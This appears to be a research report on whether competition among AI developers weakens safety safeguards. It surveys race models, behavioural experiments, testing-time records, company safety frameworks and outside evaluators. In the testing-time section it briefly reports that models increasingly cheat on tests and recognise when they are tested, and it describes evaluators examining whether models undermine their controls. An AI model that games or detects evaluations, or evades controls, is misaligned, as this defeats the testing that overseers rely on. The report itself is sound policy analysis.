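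The effect of extra resources depends on whether safety work can keep up. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the effect depends on how performance and safety scale with compute. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it depends on the number of firms. In Gan's model, research on stronger models speeds up as total compute grows, but safety learning depends only on the share of compute it receives. A lab with twice as many chips, divided in the same proportions, would therefore develop stronger models faster without learning any more about safety each month. This assumption rules out much of the benefit that extra resources can have in the other two models.

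The models differ most on whether one lab can improve matters by slowing down alone. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals also slow down when a lab credibly commits to caution. Gan's model is less encouraging. If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% research share, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

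In Gan's model, whether rivals speed up or slow down when one lab slows slightly depends on the number of labs and the size of the prize. The rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe. But their odds of winning also move closer to even, where a little extra speed makes the most difference. With two labs, the greater potential loss matters more, and the rival slows down. With four, the others speed up unless the prize is worth more than eight times what each lab would keep without winning it.

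In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, restraint works when the rival reciprocates. The leader slows down, the follower catches up, and both then develop AI no faster than safety work progresses. If the rival intends to race whatever happens, the leader gives up its advantage for a temporary reduction in risk, which is worthwhile only if the danger is high. A lab deciding whether to slow down alone would need to know how its rivals would respond, and the models assume it has this knowledge.

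No model shows what labs actually do. The research organisation RAND concluded from its model that incentives would favour faster development until countries or companies could coordinate, but it acknowledged that the model did not capture the full complexity of the current race. Researchers could test the predictions directly by checking whether developers move compute from safety to speed when a new rival appears, or slow down when a competitor slows down. Such a test would need figures on how frontier developers divide their compute, which they do not publish.

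## Behavioural experiments on racing

The economic models assume that each lab works out its best choice and makes it. Behavioural experiments put people in a simple race and record their choices. They can show whether people respond to a rival as the models predict, although the participants are rarely people who run AI companies.

### A two-player race for money

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the research website Prolific. After excluding some, mostly for running out of time or failing a test on the rules, they analysed the choices of 338 players. About 44% of these players came from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

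Each player ran a company and raced one other player for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

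Choosing Unsafe risked a setback, which would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, a player's expected earnings would be:

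| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize at little risk, even in the 90% group. Few real markets reward such a small lead so heavily. Players who were sure to lose could also choose Unsafe at no risk, whereas a real company that is behind can still release a dangerous product.

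The researchers publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

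The researchers added the 10% group later, after players had not behaved as the original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the groups played at different times. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

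### What players did after a rival's move

Fernández Domingos and Han then ran exploratory analyses, which they had not planned in advance. They found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, and in some circumstances if they were behind. The table compares their fullest exploratory model with the model they had registered beforehand to test attitudes to risk, which also included these factors:

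| Factor | Exploratory model | Registered model |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step the player was ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

These coefficients measure changes in the logarithm of the odds of an Unsafe choice. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a player's chance of choosing Unsafe would rise from 50% to 65% after an Unsafe move by the rival. In the registered model, it would rise only to 57%. Being one step behind instead of level would also raise it from 50% to about 57%, by the exploratory estimate.

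The figures apply to players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, and the figures for position also assume that the rival had chosen Safe. These conditions matter for the finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, because among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position for all situations, it was small, positive and not statistically significant once they had accounted for players' first choices.

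Exploratory results are weaker evidence because a large dataset contains many possible patterns, and some will appear by chance. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated patterns at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one that is a coincidence. Registering a prediction beforehand prevents a researcher from picking the patterns that happened to work. The response to a rival's move is harder to dismiss as chance than the effect of position, because its p-value in the exploratory model is far below 5%. It still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

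The experiment did not randomize the rivals' moves. A player's choice in round three may influence the rival's choice in round four, which then seems to influence the player's choice in round five. Two players may also choose Unsafe at similar rates simply because both like to take risks. The registered model gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe choices, which may be why its estimate of the rival's influence is less than half as large.

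Even if the response to rivals is real, the experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful. Every pair competed under the same rules, and only the maximum risk differed between groups. No one played without a rival, so the results cannot show how often people would have chosen Unsafe anyway.

A setback also harmed only the winner, who lost their own earnings. In most of the economic models, a disaster hurts every lab, and the public may suffer far more. People might be more careful if they could hurt others, or less careful if others bore most of the harm. The stakes were small too, with each player receiving £2 for about 20 minutes and a bonus of up to £5. A company director deciding whether to delay a product has much more to lose and must answer to colleagues, lawyers and regulators.

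### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same game with language models as the players. They compared seven models with 340 of the human players over the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite).

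Five of the models were small or inexpensive ones from OpenAI and Google. They differed from people and from each other in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices, leaving out the first round for people:

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
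| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded even more sharply to risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Individual people also varied far more than copies of the same model. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves, they found 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

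An average close to the human one can therefore be misleading. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost as often as people, but the rival's previous move did little to predict the model's next choice. Of the five factors tested, that move was the best predictor of people's choices.

Pham and colleagues also extended the game to three, four and five companies, using two of the models in 180 races. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of its decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. These results do not show that more rivals consistently mean less safety. The payments in each round and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of adding a rival.

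Telling models how their character felt about risk had a much larger effect than changing the number of companies. The researchers told some models that they were playing a cautious executive and others that they were playing one who liked risk. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference.

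It is also doubtful that all seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected earnings 17% of the time. When the story around the game changed but the rules and payments stayed the same, its share of Unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33%. The seven models may have understood the game better, but their moves alone do not show whether they did.

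These results are very weak evidence about how human firms behave. The models had no money at stake, and a one-sentence description of an executive could reverse their behaviour. Model players are more useful for testing a design before paying people to take part, for instance to see whether a small change in wording alters the results. They would be more relevant if companies let AI systems decide when to skip a safety check. The instructions given to those systems might then matter more than the number of competitors.

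### Role-play exercises

Role-play can include negotiation, government policy and unexpected crises, which a 20-minute game leaves out. In the board game *Intelligence Rising*, participants play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years.

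Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped develop the game, told Axios that who held power in the United States tended to be one of the biggest influences on how a game went. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players sometimes still prioritised AI safety if they treated it as part of national security. This suggests that rivalry between countries does not always lead governments to neglect safety, and that what a government thinks it is competing for may matter as much as how hard it competes.

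This evidence is less precise than a count of Safe and Unsafe choices. Facilitators may remember dramatic games better than dull ones, and they influence the games they run. The designers also wrote the rules to simulate a race, so players can be expected to race. As in the two-player experiment, no comparison group played a version without rivals.

Gruetzemacher also said that players of an online version tended to lose interest or answer emails. Fernández Domingos and Han reduced this problem with a comprehension test and a two-minute limit on each decision. But online players with little money at stake may still think less about a choice than a board of directors would.

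### Whether "arms race" language changes opinions

Competition could also weaken safeguards through politics, if talk of a race makes people less willing to accept rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI companies use rivalry with China as a central argument against regulation. Their use of this argument does not show that it persuades anyone. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read about AI either with or without mention of a race, then ask both groups about safeguards.

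The closest experiment comes from a survey of Americans that GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, ran in about 2018. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives a sample of 2,000. The researchers randomly divided respondents into four groups. One group read no article, and each of the others read a different short one. The first article said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second said that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and added that AI should serve all of humanity.

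Respondents then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The second statement gave common safety standards as an example of cooperation. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the article about the risk of war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but that the articles otherwise changed little. The call to stay ahead of China had no clear effect on either answer.

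This experiment is weak evidence against the idea that race language easily changes opinions. Every respondent, including those who read no article, first read that "an AI arms race is beginning", so there was no comparison group that hadn't seen race language. Respondents answered questions about military spending and cooperation, but not about whether a company should test a model for longer before releasing it. A short article may also have less effect than years of speeches, and opinions about AI may have changed since 2018.

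More recent surveys suggest that many people want both safety and national leadership. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also found broad agreement with the White House's description of a race. But when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked American voters to choose between the two in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

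*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries judged policies whose features varied at random. On average, respondents in every country preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation. The randomisation makes this good evidence of what people prefer, but the researchers did not vary whether respondents had read about a race, so the experiment, like the polls, cannot show whether race language would lower support for safeguards. None of these studies measured the opinions of the people who set safeguards inside AI companies.

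### The same task with and without a rival

To test directly whether competition makes people less careful, researchers could adapt the game by Fernández Domingos and Han and randomly assign players to three groups. All of them would have the same two options, the same extra payment for Unsafe and the same maximum risk:

| Group | Rival | How a player wins the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Another player | By finishing ahead |
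| Target | None | By beating a hidden target, drawn from the final positions in earlier races |
| No race | None | By a coin toss at the end |

In the no-race group, about half the players would win the prize and face the risk of a setback, much as in a real race, but going faster would not improve their chances. The difference between this group and the race group would measure the whole effect of competing. The target group would have a similar financial reason to hurry but no rival to react to. If it chose Unsafe as often as the race group, the prize for speed would explain the behaviour. If the race group chose Unsafe more often, having a rival would itself have an effect.

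Such an experiment would cost less than £8,000 at the original rates of pay, even with 360 people in each of the three groups. Judging by the variation among players in the original study, about 360 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, and about 90 would be enough for a difference of 10 points. The race group would need more people, because the two players in a pair influence each other.

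Researchers could then change one feature at a time. They could make a setback wipe out both players' earnings, to see whether people are more careful when they can harm someone else. They could replace "technological supremacy" with a neutral description for half the pairs, to test whether race language affects choices as well as opinions. They could also recruit managers and engineers from AI companies, who would be harder to find but closer to the people whose decisions matter.

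The no-race group would be the most informative addition. Its players would have little reason to choose Unsafe, since each such choice would earn them less than 3p and risk a £2 prize. If they still chose it in more than half of the rounds, much of the risk-taking in the original experiment probably came from something other than competition, such as boredom, curiosity or a misunderstanding of the rules.

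## Records of testing time and written safety commitments

Records about companies give more direct evidence than a game does of how competition affects safeguards, because they concern real models and deadlines. But the records are patchy, and most come from companies, testers and critics with a stake in the argument.

### Testing time before release

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some safety testers only days to examine its newest models. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarised the report, some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster.

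Automation can greatly speed up some tests. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the system to match the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met this goal almost three months early. But Anthropic judged its own result, and searching for ways past a known filter is easier to automate than searching for dangers nobody has thought of. If a danger took two months to find by hand, a one-week test would catch it only if automation made the search almost nine times faster.

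The contrast between six months and a few days may also exaggerate the change, because it compares the testing time for one model with the shortest time any tester had for another. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside testers of o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final candidates for release. Some testers could therefore have had a few days with the final version after a longer period with earlier ones, though an early checkpoint may lack abilities the final model has.

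METR made a similar complaint under its own name. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time to test o3 and another new model, o4-mini, than it had for the earlier o1. METR expected the models to score higher with more effort to draw out their abilities, so its results may have understated what they could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

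In July 2026, some testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model, with a usage limit. The work had also become harder because models were cheating more on tests and learning to recognise them, and larger tests needed more compute. A realistic hacking test may require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A week of testing in 2026 may therefore reveal less about a model than a week did in 2023.

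Outsiders have gained access in other ways. OpenAI writes that it has expanded its work with outside testers since GPT-4, and that the tests of GPT-5 covered deception, hacking, laboratory planning and long tasks the model carries out alone. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies let METR study their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR designed the exercise to run periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

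| Date | What outsiders tested | Time or access |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Six months |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's newest models | Days, for some testers |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (METR) | Less time than for o1 |
| Early 2026 | Several companies' best internal models (METR) | Unedited reasoning and non-public information |
| July 2026 | Models from unnamed companies | Days instead of weeks, for some testers |

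Earlier access for testers could make up for a shorter wait before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the most important point for preventing harm, because a dangerous model could cause harm during training or internal tests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that included pre-release checkpoints. Some outside testers probably now get less time just before a release, but it is unknown whether outside testing as a whole has shrunk, because companies do not publish the total hours testers spend on each model.

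Competition is a plausible cause of shorter tests. City AM attributed OpenAI's shorter tests to its race with Google, Meta and xAI, but did not cite any internal decision to cut a test because of a rival. More frequent releases would also leave less time for testing. A company that releases a model every two months cannot test each one for six months unless it tests three at once. Competition or faster research may explain the frequent releases. Outside testers also have little power to ask for more time, because companies give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on the companies' "good side".

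### Late safety reports

Developers usually publish the results of a model's safety tests in a system card or model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

A company can publish its report late even if it tested on time. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. But people used the model for weeks before outsiders could check the results, which weakened public scrutiny as a safeguard. Neither company named a rival as the reason. Competition could still have affected Google's choice of release date, and a company under no pressure might have delayed the release until the report was ready.

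California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, may have made this harder. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, so developers can still release smaller ones without a report.

### Competitor clauses

The idea behind a competitor clause is marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a company can argue that its own strong safeguards no longer protect anyone. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, compared the safety frameworks of 13 organisations for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At least six measured their own risk partly against competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI,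 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Four of them show how much the clauses differ:

| Company | Framework | Wording | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires | In use in September 2026, with a rewrite announced |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Replaced in February 2026 |
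| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Some safeguards lose social value "if not broadly applied" | Later updates may differ |
| Meta | February 2025 | A critical threat "would not occur without this particular model" | Meta has since published a fuller framework |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and share information that supports this judgement. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's old clause applied even if a rival was only about to cross a danger threshold. If Anthropic had used it, the company would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government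 to act.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September but kept a passage that allows it to lower the security around a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

On a literal reading of Meta's definition, a competitor's release could move a Meta model below the critical threshold without Meta deciding to relax any safeguard. If Meta and another company built equally dangerous models and the other company released first, the threat could occur without Meta's model. Meta's model would then no longer count as critical, even though it hadn't changed. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

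Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can download a model that explains how to carry out an attack, a filter on a second model will do little to stop a determined attacker, and it will still refuse some harmless requests. Williams and colleagues point out that the attacker still has to know about the unprotected model and find it easy to use. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful to an attacker than either one alone.

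The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second careless company exposes more users to the same danger. Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

A company would also find it hard to check that its rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and their announcements may exaggerate what their models can do. Companies have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet established whether the model had crossed the threshold that required stronger protection.

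Under clauses like these, the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. Suppose six companies have safeguards of strength 10 and one of them drops to 4. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would still let it drop to just above 4. Williams and colleagues also describe a slower decline, in which each company makes a change too small to matter by itself. If six companies in turn each raised the industry's total risk by 10%, the total would end up 77% higher.

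These clauses let companies reduce their safeguards, but they don't show that any company has done so. OpenAI promised to announce any use of its clause, and no such announcement is known. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, required stronger safeguards for Astra, the company's most dangerous model, which it classed as the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The clauses are good evidence that companies expect their rivals' behaviour to influence their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues found no framework that openly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason, though they think companies may be worried about it.

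### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI added its competitor clause when it revised the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported two other changes that appeared to loosen the rules. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but now it would consider releasing a "high" risk model with appropriate safeguards. It also stopped tracking manipulation under the framework, and said it would address that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used released models.

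The change from "medium" to "high" is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, whereas the 2025 levels describe what a model could do without them. A model that now counts as "high" might have counted as "medium" under the old rules once OpenAI had added safeguards. OpenAI did weaken its safeguard against manipulation, because monitoring after release cannot stop a company from releasing a manipulative model.

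The revision came in the same month as the report about shorter tests, but competitive pressure may not explain all of it. The text links the competitor clause to rivals, but not the removal of manipulation. OpenAI may have removed manipulation because it doubted that tests before release could measure the danger, a position it took again a year later. In May 2026, the law led OpenAI to list harmful manipulation as a risk again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties. But OpenAI called its approach exploratory and still preferred monitoring to testing before release.

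OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework in August 2026. Constantin reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and, in OpenAI's view, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The Hugging Face breach and the finding that Astra might be critically dangerous prompted the decision. In both cases the pressure came from the danger of OpenAI's own models. The following month OpenAI said it was working on a framework that would formally include its new requirement for safety documentation before frontier training continues. That would add a check at a stage where the 2025 version had few.

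### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained the best-known promise of this kind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The only exception that depended on a rival's actions was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have used it only after consulting governments.

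Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still in force in early December (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include the more demanding safeguards, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

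Its main reason is a collective action problem: if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic removed a duty from its policy and named rivals as a reason, which is the strongest evidence in the public record that competition weakened a written safeguard. But Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what rivals might do rather than to a particular launch. Anthropic also doesn't identify, in its explanation, a model that the old policy would have stopped.

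Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change. It writes that it had found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" for future models, and that it cannot yet say which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. It may also have doubted that it could meet its own standards in time. For the most capable models, it recommends security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand attacks by most states, but its own plan is to fund ambitious research into better security. A company that expected to miss a deadline would have reason to remove it even without competitors, and competition would be a more flattering explanation than not being ready.

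In place of the old duty, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its rivals:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it will do |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic has or soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their measures, and delay until it can |
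| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader can take more safety precautions as its lead grows. None of the commitments requires a delay when a close rival has a highly capable model and weak safeguards, which is when a race to the bottom is most likely. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models without being obliged to, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

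The first two commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the rate of AI progress. In July 2026 it clarified that a model would not qualify if AI tools were only keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The clarification also delays when the commitments take effect.

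The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and explain why the benefits justify those risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being just as risky, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. These new duties make decisions more visible but do not force Anthropic to stop.

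Critics and defenders mostly disagree about what the old promise was worth. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's latest index called such changes a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse this one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also thinks the company has given up on hard commitments, but in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he credits it with changing the rule openly instead of quietly breaking it later. He approves of a description of the change as Anthropic no longer pretending that it would pause alone at certain limits. If that is right, the policy changed more than the company's behaviour did. Anthropic goes further and argues that keeping the promise could have made the world less safe. That depends on how much good a leading developer's safety research does, which is very hard to measure.

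Anthropic had made some smaller changes earlier. In October 2024 it replaced its three-monthly tests with tests every six months, or whenever a measure of training resources had grown fourfold. It said the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model, from the threats that one security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and much less from theft. The change narrowed the standard, and its timing suggests that the launch may have influenced the decision. But a company can want to meet a launch date for many reasons, and there is no sign that Anthropic was responding to a particular rival.

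### The AI Safety Index

An outside score can show whether a company's safeguards have changed overall, but not why. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each company in each area against absolute standards, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

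| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose, helped by a more detailed safety framework. The four did not necessarily cut their safeguards. The institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the summer index, and a company could lose marks on these without changing its safety tests. A grade can also fall because models have become more dangerous and reviewers expect more. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not answer the survey, so reviewers had less information about them.

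OpenAI's overall grade fell, but it ranked first in risk assessment, which includes outside testing, because it had a broader set of tests and worked with a range of testers. A company can test for more dangers while giving some testers less time, and a single grade would not show both changes.

The index is more useful on pause pledges. It concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when a model came close to a danger limit, and that some had cited their competitors' behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since voiced support for slowing or pausing development, but only if rivals in several countries stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The economic models would predict this position for companies that would rather hold back together than race, but would rather race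 than hold back alone. It would also suit a company that wanted credit for supporting a pause but expected never to have to join one.

The grades are less consistent with the claim that competition erodes safeguards. The three developers with the strongest models compete most closely with one another, and they received the three highest grades. They also have more money for safety work and attract more scrutiny from governments and the press. The ranking can't separate these influences, so it can't show whether the leaders would have done better with fewer rivals. It also predates the Hugging Face breach and the new safeguards that followed.

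### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, usually with more access than a tester who receives only a finished model. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report.

OpenAI's programme followed in November, with agreements of different lengths. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation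 and similar behaviour. These periods are much longer than the few days some testers had before a release, but the work is different and a release does not have to wait for it.

Competition seems to have strengthened a safeguard in this case. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. A company may match a competitor's safeguard to keep the trust of customers, staff or governments. Anthropic's policy now formally commits the company to try to match a rival's better safeguard. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. The Hugging Face breach had alarmed the public, and OpenAI presented the evaluator programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

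OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

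OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Within two months the safeguard had shrunk from what was promised, though it still went further than what OpenAI had before September. Fear that secrets would reach competitors may partly explain the gap, since assessors from the same organisation can work for more than one company, but ordinary caution about confidential information would explain it too.

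### Legal duties

New laws limit how far a company can relax its safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bars it from deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level and requires it to document why it considers the risk acceptable. The framework's rules for accepting a risk do not mention competitors. Anthropic also covers its legal obligations in documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so it could drop its voluntary promise to pause without changing what the law requires of it.

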